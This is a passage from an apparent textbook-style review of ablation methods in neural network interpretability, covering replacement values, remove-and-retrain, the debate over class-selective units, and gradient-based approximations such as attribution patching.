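An unsuitable fill can also make a network look better. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by the gradient of the loss and replaced the lowest-ranked ones with the dataset's average value. On the ten-digit task, replacing 10 percent of the pixels raised accuracy from 99.03 to 99.6 percent. They also saw improvements at some levels of occlusion in a network that detects singing in audio.

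The first-order estimate of the change explains much of this:

change in loss ≈ gradient × (replacement value − original value).

The lowest-ranked pixels had positive gradients, so darkening a bright one should reduce the loss, and replacing a dark one with the brightest value should increase it. When Subramanian and colleagues used the brightest value as the replacement, the behaviour of the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels did reverse.

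Computing the gradient of the loss requires the correct label, so the choice of pixels leaks the answer, which helps explain the improvement. In a version with only zeros and ones, the network still reached 99.5 percent accuracy when all but two of the 784 pixels were replaced with the average. The two remaining pixels were in the centre for a one and off-centre for a zero, so their positions revealed the class. This leak less easily explains the effect of the fill. With the same two pixels left and the darkest value used instead of the average, accuracy fell to 78.7 percent.

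### What retraining fixes

If the network performs badly because its training data contained no such inputs, one remedy is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68 percent accuracy to 0.5 percent on the altered ones. Networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so lost information cannot explain most of the original drop.

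They turned this into a test of attribution methods called ROAR, for remove and retrain. For each method, they ranked the pixels of every image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent in both the training and the test images, and trained five new networks on the result. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. Three common gradient-based methods seemed to work when the networks were not retrained, but with retraining they were no better than random rankings, and often worse. The comparison covered 18 variants and did not include occlusion maps.

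Retraining gets the network used to the fill, but as with LOCO, the new accuracy is that of a different network. Suppose a boat classifier relies entirely on water. If every patch of water is replaced with grey, a new network can learn to recognise hulls and sails, and its accuracy may not fall at all. A map that correctly showed the first classifier's reliance on water would then fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that redundant inputs can hide a loss. *GANMEX* describes ROAR as mainly a measure of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

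Hooker and colleagues' toy experiment shows the same gap. They made data with 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed these features without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They take the early fall as a sign that testing without retraining is misleading. But all 16 features also shared a common source of noise, in different proportions. A linear model can use a feature that contains no information about the label to subtract that noise from the features that do. Replacing that feature then disrupts a calculation the original model was making, even though a new model could manage without the feature.

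ROAR scores can also improve when an attribution map has gained no information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished attribution maps without using the model or the data, and the scores often improved. Song and colleagues traced this to a bias in favour of blurry masks, which they found on three image datasets.

Hase and colleagues avoid the change of network by removing tokens during the original training. They train on each example and on a copy with the same label that keeps only 5 to 50 percent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with removed tokens by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between replacement methods. It also changed the explanations. On one question-answering dataset, removing the words that a random search picked lowered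 the confidence of normally trained classifiers by 55.8 points and that of the new classifiers by 31.6.

If the people who need explanations also deploy this classifier, the scores describe the network in use, but not an existing classifier trained in the ordinary way. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. Training with half the patches missing considerably changed ResNet-50's response to missing patches, but made little difference to the vision transformer with dropped tokens.

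### Overwriting a neuron

The choice of replacement value is just as important inside the network. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value that the neuron had on another, randomly chosen input.

A neuron whose activation is always about 5 and whose outgoing weight to a neuron in the next layer is 2 adds about 10 to that neuron's input every time. Zero ablation removes the 10, so it measures this constant offset. Mean ablation changes almost nothing, which reflects how little information the neuron carries about the network's input, since its activation is nearly the same for every input.

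Losing an offset can still do damage. Suppose the next neuron's other inputs add up to between −9 and −7. With the extra 10, its total is between 1 and 3, so it passes on the variation in those inputs. Without the 10, the total is always negative and the ReLU always outputs 0. Zero ablation of an uninformative neuron has then blocked information from the other inputs. A researcher who wanted to delete the neuron could prevent this by adding 10 to the next neuron's constant, which would affect the next neuron in the same way as mean ablation.

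The choice of replacement value can also reverse the ranking of two neurons. Suppose neuron A alternates between 4.9 and 5.1 and has an outgoing weight of 2, while neuron B alternates between 0 and 2 and has a weight of 3. The table shows how much the next neuron's input shifts on average, ignoring the direction of the shift.

| Replacement | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 3 |
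| Resample | 0.2 | 3 |

Zero ablation makes A more than three times as important as B. The other two make B 15 times as important as A.

Mean and resample ablation shift B's contribution by the same amount on average here. Mean ablation always shifts it by 3, while resampling leaves it unchanged half the time and shifts it by 6 the other half. The average squared shift is therefore twice as large under resampling. If small shifts have little effect on later layers but large ones disrupt them, resampling will do more harm.

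Each choice can also take the network off-distribution. Zero is a normal activation for a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive, but not for neuron A. Neuron B has a mean activation of 1, a value it never takes. Resampling always supplies a value that the neuron does produce, but that value may be inconsistent with the network's other activations. For example, if a neuron is active for plural subjects, copying its activation from a singular sentence into a plural one supplies the wrong grammatical number instead of just removing that information.

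A mean also depends on the dataset used to compute it. For example, a neuron might be active only when a prompt contains a list of names. If every prompt in the dataset contains such a list, the mean is close to the neuron's usual activation, so the ablation changes little. A mean over ordinary text is close to zero, so the ablation removes the signal that a list of names is present.

Zintgraf and colleagues also extended their averaging to hidden units. They run the later layers with many values that the unit might have had and average the results, which can give a different result from running them once with the average value. For example, suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, h − 1), where h is neuron B's activation. The later neuron's output is 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5, but setting h to its mean of 1 gives an output of 0.

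### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, choose the constant that does the least harm. The effect of unit i is

min over a of E[loss with unit i set to a] − E[loss of the original network],

where E is the average over a dataset. The same constant a has to serve for every input, so the unit can no longer pass on anything about a particular one. Their reasoning is that an ablation can raise the loss in two ways, by deleting information and by giving later layers misleading values. The best constant keeps the second kind of damage as small as a constant can.

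For example, suppose that neuron B's network has an average loss of 0.5, and that fixing the neuron at a constant gives a loss of 1.1 at 0, 1.4 at 1, and 0.9 at 2. If no other constant does better than 2, the effects are:

| Ablation | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Resample | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Optimal | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The optimal effect can't be larger than the others on the same data. The search for the optimal constant includes both zero and the mean. Resampling from independently chosen inputs gives the average loss over several constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of those losses.

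The main drawback is that a researcher has to find a separate constant for every unit, and the right constant depends on the loss and the dataset. The constant may also be a value the unit never takes. The effect can be negative if a fixed value gives a lower loss than the unit's own activations, for instance because the constant corrects an error made elsewhere in the network.

### How far do the rankings move?

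Zhang and Nanda (2023) provide early evidence from real language models that the apparent location of factual knowledge depended partly on how the prompt was corrupted. They corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words or by swapping those words for similar ones, then restored activations from the original run. When they looked for the components that recall facts, noise produced a strong peak in the middle MLP layers, and swapping produced a much weaker one. They recommended swapping because noise can put the network off-distribution. The experiments used models from the GPT-2 family, so the size of the difference may not carry over to current models.

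A researcher can therefore treat agreement between replacement values as evidence that an effect is robust. Disagreement is informative too, because each replacement answers a different question:

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Fixed colour, or zero | How does the output compare with a run in which this part has that fixed value? |
| Blur | Does the output depend on fine detail here? |
| Fill predicted from the surroundings | What does this part add to what its surroundings already reveal? |
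| Mean activation | Does it matter when this unit departs from its usual value? |
| Activation from another input | Does it matter that this unit's value came from this input? |
| Optimal constant | How well can the network do if this unit has to be the same for every input? |
| Any fill, followed by retraining | Can a new network learn the task without this part? |

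## What did ablating single neurons in image classifiers show?

Researchers often describe the units of an image classifier by what activates them, such as dog faces or wheels. In 2018, two groups used ablation to test whether classifiers rely most on the units that respond most selectively. Their conclusions seemed to contradict each other, and much of the disagreement, though not all, came from the choice of readout.

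### Networks that memorise

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set out to explain why some networks do well on new images while others do well only on their training images. To produce networks that had to memorise, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so a photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck". No pattern connects the shuffled labels to the images, so a network can only learn them one by one.

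The researchers tested three networks: a fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer convolutional network for ImageNet. After training, they set more and more units to zero in random order and recorded how accuracy fell, a procedure called cumulative ablation. A unit was a single neuron in the MNIST network and a whole channel in the other two. They measured accuracy on the training images because no network can predict shuffled labels for new images.

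Accuracy started near 100 percent in every network, but as units were ablated it fell much faster in those that had learned shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues had expected this because memorising many unrelated labels should take up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use.

The researchers found a similar pattern without shuffling any labels. They trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are the same and −1 if they are reversed.) The area could therefore help in choosing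 between training settings without a separate test set. When the researchers used it to choose from random groups of 48 settings, they picked one of the best five 83 percent of the time, but the very best only 13 percent of the time.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave only limited protection against ablation. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels kept their accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate, but their accuracy fell sharply soon afterwards. A memorising network can stay accurate under dropout by storing the same information in several units, but training does not encourage more copies than the dropout rate requires.

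Batch normalisation rescales each channel's activations during training, using their mean and spread over the current batch of images. CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation were much more robust to cumulative ablation than those without it.

All these experiments replaced activations with zero. Morcos and colleagues also tried mean ablation on the CIFAR-10 networks and found that it did more damage, perhaps because a channel's mean can be further off-distribution than zero.

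### Class selectivity and average loss

The same paper then asked whether the units with the strongest preference for one class were also the most important. Morcos and colleagues measured this preference with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A channel's activation is its average over the whole map. A unit that averages 2 on cats and 0.5 on everything else has a selectivity of (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit active on only one.

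The index does not depend on the scale of the activations, so averages of 0.02 and 0.005 also give 0.6, even though zeroing a unit with such small activations might change almost nothing. The index can also be close to 1 for a unit that responds to several classes. A unit that is equally active on ten dog breeds out of 1,000 classes and silent on the rest has a selectivity of 0.98.

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and measured the rise in loss on test images. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective channels did no more harm than ablating unselective ones.

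The index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class, so they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts information about many classes, and got similar results. They also found that batch normalisation, which had made networks more robust, made their channels less selective. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying such units to understand a network might mislead researchers.

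### The average over all classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that measuring average accuracy had hidden much of what the selective units do. An average over all classes is a poor way to detect damage to one of them. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points and leaves the other 999 unchanged, average accuracy falls by 50/1,000 = 0.05 points.

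Average accuracy can even rank units in the opposite order from their largest effects on any one class. If ablating a second unit lowers accuracy by one point on each of 300 of the 1,000 classes, the average falls by 0.3 points. The unit then appears six times as important as the first, although no class loses more than one point. Average accuracy therefore favours units that have small effects on many classes, and those units are likely to have low class selectivity.

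Zhou and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. They ablated a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, which fixes its output at zero, and measured accuracy on held-out images for each class separately.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Ablating it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Averaged over all 365 classes, those 38 points come to about 0.1 points, or about half of the overall loss. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points, or about 100 of the class's 200 test images. For more than half of the units in that layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points,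 but ablating a single unit in any of the three layers tested never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The largest accuracy loss among 365 classes will be larger than the average loss even if the losses are random. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues treated a layer's activations as coordinates, rotated the axes at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. This removes a random mixture of all the units. The largest class losses were smaller than those from ablating actual units, so picking the worst class does not fully explain the concentrated damage.

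They also ablated groups of units, building each group by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units chosen this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of the same size made almost no difference.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity does not identify the units that matter most for overall accuracy. But it did help predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was ablated, and how large that loss would be. They trained a simple classifier on the selectivity scores of units in three networks and tested it on units from two others. It predicted the most damaged class correctly 38 percent of the time, out of 365 classes.

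It is less clear how well selectivity predicts a unit's importance. Zhou and colleagues called its correlation with the largest class loss particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of them from Morcos's group, responded in their review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that the correlation was relatively weak, at about −0.22. It is negative because the losses are negative numbers, so more selective units do tend to cause larger losses. But it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the rankings. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant even when measured by the largest class loss.

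The size of a unit's weights may predict the effect of ablating it better than its selectivity does. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the sum of the absolute weights predicted both the overall loss and the largest class loss. This fits the point that selectivity ignores scale, since a selective unit also needs a substantial influence on later layers for its removal to matter.

### The units behind "ski resort"

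In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked whether a few units could account for the recognition of a whole class. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, and set some of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to zero without retraining. For each class, they used training images to rank the units by their individual effects, then ablated groups of units and measured the result on held-out images. Using separate images matters because a unit's high rank on the training images is partly due to chance.

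Their readout was the accuracy with which the network could tell one class from all the others, with chance at 50 percent. For "ski resort", the results were:

| Units set to zero | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units were therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient for it, at least within that layer. They were far from sufficient for the network's full task, because the network could barely name a scene with only those 20 units kept. The other classes followed the same pattern. Ablating the 20 most important units for each class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0 percent, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by an average of 3.6 points.

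The four units most important to the ski resort class responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues identified what a unit responded to by comparing the regions where it was most active with the regions that a separate model had labelled as snow, trees and so on. Units that were important to many classes matched visible concepts more closely than units important to one class or none.

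A unit that clearly detects snow can still have fairly low class selectivity, because snow appears in many kinds of scene. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and noted that their result might not extend to selectivity for features. So ablating class-selective units can have weak effects even if ablating units that detect objects or parts has strong ones.

### Single neurons and pairs in a small network

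In large classifiers, no single unit has much effect on overall accuracy. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found much larger effects in a network with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. They trained it on MNIST, where it classified 94.6 percent of test digits correctly. They ablated a neuron by setting all its incoming weights to zero, which fixed its activation at zero because the network had no bias terms.

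| Neuron ablated | Change in overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | −25.4 points | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 19 | −11.6 points | Mostly affects 1 |
| 6 | −1.4 points | Little effect on any digit |

Neuron 19 had the most specific role, but neuron 12 mattered far more overall because it supported several digits. This agrees with both 2018 papers that a specialised neuron can be important to its class without being especially important to performance averaged across classes.

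Meyes and colleagues found that ablating a neuron regularly corrected some digits that the intact network had got wrong, so the gain for the digit 5 was not unusual. They suggest that training leaves the network wrong on a few digits because this lets it get many more right.

They then ablated pairs of neurons in the first hidden layer and found joint effects larger than the sum of the single-unit effects. Neurons 4 and 16 showed the largest excess. The network misclassified more than half of the sixes when both were ablated, but not when only one was. Accuracy gains could also exceed the sum. Ablating neuron 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points and ablating neuron 10 raised it by 0.45, but ablating both raised it by 5.16.

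Meyes and colleagues interpret the excess losses as redundancy: while one neuron remains, it still represents the features that the network needs. But accuracy can show the same pattern when the neurons' contributions simply add up. Suppose the logit for the correct digit, "6", is 3 higher than any other, and two neurons each contribute 2 to this lead. Removing either neuron leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays right, but removing both leaves a deficit of 1 and makes the answer wrong. Yet each neuron has the same effect on the logits whether or not the other is present. A researcher would need to measure the logits to tell the two explanations apart.

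The same paper also tested whether retraining restores accuracy in a much larger network, VGG-19, trained on ImageNet. Meyes and colleagues ablated 25 percent of the channels in one of the two layers where ablation did the most harm. After one epoch of retraining (one pass through the training images), top-5 accuracy was within 1 point of its original value. They repeated this cycle until about 80 percent of the layer's channels were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points. As with the layers that Zeiler and Fergus removed, this recovery does not show that the missing channels had contributed nothing. In one of the two layers, accuracy before retraining varied by up to 30 points depending on which channels the researchers had ablated.

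### Changing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablating single units could not settle the dispute. Besides the problem of redundancy, ablation removes selective units from a network that has already learned to use them, so it can't show whether the network had to learn them.

They therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

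loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity.

Training reduces the loss, so a positive α encourages selective units and a negative α discourages them. The average covers all the convolutional layers but not the output layer, where each unit has to represent one class.

Discouraging selectivity improved test accuracy in a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With α at −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. Accuracy was back to about its original level at a selectivity of 0.12, and it declined once selectivity fell below about 0.10. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25 percent at the strongest. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 caused no loss of accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 caused a loss of about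 2 percent.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had merely moved class preferences from single units to combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that these had become less selective too.

This is good evidence that a network can classify images well with much less class selectivity than it would normally learn. But as with retraining after removal, the evidence is about a new network. An ordinary network may still rely on its selective units, as Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet relied on its waterfall unit.

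Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn selective units they don't need. They tracked ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in all but the last of the network's four main groups of layers. Final accuracy fell when they discouraged selectivity from the start, but changed little when they waited until the fifth epoch to do so. They propose that selective units in the earlier layers are mostly left over from a crude strategy the network uses at the beginning of training.

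They also ablated channels cumulatively, either at random or starting with the most selective. Random ablation did more damage to overall accuracy throughout training in the first three groups of layers, but removing the selective channels did more damage in the last group. So whether ablating selective channels does more damage than ablating random ones depends on depth as well as on the readout. The bed unit and the ski resort units both came from the last convolutional layer of their networks, where selective units are closest to the output.

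### Tests on newer vision models

Recent experiments on vision transformers and other newer models have also found specialised units whose removal mainly harms specific abilities. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose units are arranged on a sheet, a little like the surface of the brain. Suppressing the top 10 percent of face-selective units in its vision component reduced face identification to almost zero but left accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely unchanged. Because many units were suppressed together, this does not show that any one of them was necessary.

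Ablating selected groups of units in transformers also lowers accuracy more than ablating random units. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), ablating the units that a search had linked to a concept lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, against 0.81 points for the same number of random units. The paper used logits as the readout for convolutional networks but accuracy for transformers, because layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations, can shrink a difference in logits even when the final decision changes.

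*ReMem* (2025) ablated single neurons in a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. It scored each neuron by the largest relative change that ablating it caused, on any image, in the vector from which the model predicts a class. Like Zhou and colleagues' largest class loss, this score can pick up a neuron that matters only rarely. The highest-scoring neurons in the last MLP layers were closely tied to particular classes. Yet some of these layers could be removed entirely without much loss of performance, so large effects on single images again went together with small effects on average.

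Other work supports Morcos and colleagues' caution about selective units. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy corruption found in radar images. Restoring only those neurons did not improve the model's reconstruction of the image.

### How much of the dispute was about the readout?

Zhou and colleagues reproduced the finding that ablating a selective unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy, and their data showed how this could be true even when accuracy on one class fell by 50 points. To that extent, the two groups had measured different things. Someone who wants to shrink a network may care mainly about overall accuracy, but someone who needs it to recognise bedrooms has to check accuracy on that class.

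Averaging is a weaker explanation for the results on small datasets. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 50 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, which is easy to detect. Yet Morcos and colleagues found their clearest negative correlation in networks trained on such datasets. Units in early layers often respond to edges and textures that many classes share, which could make less selective units more important for any readout that covers all the classes.

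Selectivity is not a reliable substitute for ablation, even when the effects of ablation are measured separately for each class. The correlation is about 0.22, so many selective units have little effect on any class. Selectivity can suggest which units to test and which classes to check, but researchers have to ablate the units to find out whether the network depends on them.

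## What does it cost to ablate every neuron, and can gradients replace it?

An occlusion map of one photograph takes a few hundred runs of a network, but ablating every neuron in a language model, one at a time, takes hundreds of thousands of runs for a single prompt. Researchers therefore usually estimate most ablation effects from gradients and ablate only a few neurons.

### Counting the runs

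Mozer and Smolensky noted in 1988 that removing n units one at a time and measuring the error on p inputs takes about n × p runs of the network. Measuring the intact network's error for comparison adds only p runs.

For an occlusion map, n is the number of patch positions. A 50-pixel square moving in steps of 10 pixels over a 224-pixel image has 18 positions per side, or 324 in all. The language model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in all.

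| Experiment | Runs |
|---|---|
| One occlusion map | 324 |
| Every neuron, one prompt | 458,752 |
| Every neuron, 1,000 prompts | about 459 million |
| Every pair of neurons, one prompt | about 105 billion |

At 1,000 runs per second, the occlusion map would take a third of a second. Ablating every neuron on 1,000 prompts would take just over five days, and ablating every pair on one prompt would take more than three years. Calculating exact Shapley values, which average over many joint removals, would take far more runs.

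One way to speed up ablation is batching, which means running many copies of the same prompt in parallel with a different neuron overwritten in each. Batching uses the hardware more efficiently but doesn't reduce the number of calculations.

Another way to reduce the computation is to reuse earlier results. Overwriting a neuron in layer 20 changes nothing in layers 1 to 19, so a researcher can store the outputs of those layers and recalculate only what comes afterwards. This saves about half the computation, averaged over all the neurons.

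The saving is larger if the researcher overwrites the neuron only at the last token. Attention in these models doesn't use later tokens, so the calculations for earlier tokens stay the same. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the researcher redoes only about a hundredth of the work, but the result measures only the neuron's importance at that token.

A third approach is to ablate neurons in groups. If ablating 1,000 neurons together changes nothing, a researcher can set them all aside after one test. If it does change the answer, they can split the group in half and test each half. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, show that under certain conditions the number of tests grows in proportion to

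k log(N/k) + k,

where k is the number of influential units among N. With 100 influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, this expression comes to about 1,300 (using base-2 logarithms), compared with 458,752 separate tests. On arithmetic problems and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, their search found 97.0 percent of the strongest units at 2.14 percent of the cost of testing all of them. Their units were the coordinates of each MLP layer's output, not its hidden neurons.

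Group search works only if a strong unit's effect is still visible when its whole group is ablated. If one unit raises a score by 2 and another in the same group lowers it by 2, ablating the group may leave the score unchanged, in which case the search will discard both.

### One gradient for every unit

Mozer and Smolensky avoided the n × p runs with the imaginary gate described earlier. Let E(1) be the error when the gate is 1 and E(0) the error when it is 0, so the unit's exact relevance is E(0) − E(1). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve between these points with the straight line that touches it at 1:

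E(0) ≈ E(1) + (0 − 1) × E′(1), so relevance ≈ −E′(1).

The gate multiplies the unit's activation a, so by the chain rule E′(1) equals a times the gradient of the error with respect to a. The same reasoning works for any readout f and any replacement value r:

f(x) − f(x with a replaced by r) ≈ (a − r) × ∂f/∂a.

Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, gives ∂f/∂a for every unit in a single backward pass, which takes about as much compute as one or two forward passes. For 1,000 prompts, a researcher can therefore estimate the zero-ablation effects of all 458,752 neurons from 1,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes. The same gradients work for other replacement values, since only r changes. Resample ablation needs one more forward pass per prompt to supply r.

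Mozer and Smolensky compared the estimate with exact removal in the four-input network described earlier, which needed only input A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact relevance | 5.36 | close to 0 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The estimate for A is less than a tenth of the exact value, but it is still about 15 times as large as any of the others. The estimates are therefore good enough to identify the important input, but not to measure how much the error would rise without it. The shortfall probably comes from the network's squashing functions, which flatten out at high and low values. Once training has pushed the output close to its limit, a small change in A barely moves it, but removing A moves it much further.

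The estimate also depends on the readout. In another experiment, the output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule "A and B", which gives the right answer in 15 of the 16 possible cases, and the other learned the exception. With the absolute error as the readout, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranks the exception unit higher. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error itself, so it is close to zero for cases that the network has learned well. The network learned the exception last, so that case dominated the squared-error estimates.

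The loss of a modern classifier has the same problem. In the two-class example from the first section, ablating the unit raised the loss by 0.016 on the input that the classifier was nearly certain about. The first-order estimate of that rise is only 0.005, even if the estimate of the change in the logit is exactly right.

Researchers later used the same product of activation and gradient for pruning, which removes units to make a network smaller and faster. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov and colleagues (2016) ranked channels by the product's absolute value and removed the lowest-ranked ones.

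In language models, the method is called attribution patching. The replacement value usually comes from a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The parent" instead of "The parents". An attention head outputs a vector, so its estimate sums the products over all coordinates. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a version that scores the connections between components. It multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the gradient at the receiving component's input (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*). Scoring every connection takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

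### Where a straight line fails

A first-order estimate can miss a large effect when a later part of the network is saturated, meaning that further input barely changes its output. For example, suppose that a neuron with activation a determines the score through the S-shaped function σ:

score = σ(2a − 2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If a is 4, the score is 0.998. Setting a to zero lowers the score to 0.119, so the exact effect is 0.878. But the slope at 4 is 0.0049, and multiplying that by 4 gives an estimate of 0.020, about 2 percent of the exact effect.

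An estimate can also be too large. If the score is max(0, a − 3) and a is 4, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 4. Removing the neuron lowers the score by only 1, since the score can't go below zero.

Small errors in a gradient estimate matter more when a neuron's effects partly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to a logit directly but also activates a later neuron that subtracts 4, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect as −5, the estimated total is 0, so a 25 percent error in one effect makes the neuron appear to have no effect at all.

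Products cause a more systematic error. An attention head decides how much to read from a token by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key, and both can depend on the same earlier component. Edin and colleagues give an example with single numbers. If X is 3, the query is 4X = 12 and the key is 5X = 15, their product is 180. Setting X to zero therefore removes 180. The gradient counts X's influence through the query and through the key separately, which gives

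3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360,

exactly twice the true effect.

First-order estimates also can't detect interactions between neurons, because the estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members, so the estimated interaction of any pair is zero. They therefore save compute when measuring single neurons, but not when searching the 105 billion pairs for interactions.

### Averaging gradients along a path

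The standard remedy for saturation is to measure the gradient at several points between the replacement value and the actual activation, then average the results. This method is called integrated gradients. As the first section explained, the average gradient along the whole path gives the exact removal effect if only that one part moves. In the saturated example, a few points are enough to recover most of the effect:

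| Gradients averaged | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 1 (at a = 4) | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| Exact removal | 0.88 |

Moving each neuron separately would require separate runs for every neuron, as exhaustive ablation does. EAP-IG, which combines this idea with edge attribution patching, avoids this by moving all the units together. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, it averages gradients at points on a straight line between the two inputs, then multiplies the average by the activation difference.

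Moving the units together also changes what the importance score measures. Suppose the output is a + b, capped at 1, and neurons a and b are both 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both single-neuron effects are zero. If both neurons rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the effect of removing both. A high EAP-IG score for a neuron that has no effect when ablated alone is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because the neuron may be one of several that can each support the output.

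### Changing the backward pass

Other repairs keep the network's output the same but change how the gradient travels back through it. AtP*, introduced by Kramár and colleagues in 2024, addresses two causes of missed components. For saturated attention, it recalculates the attention weights exactly instead of relying on their gradient. For cancellation, it runs several backward passes, blocks the gradient through a different layer in each, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the cancellation example above, blocking the layer with the second route would change the neuron's estimate from 0 to 5.

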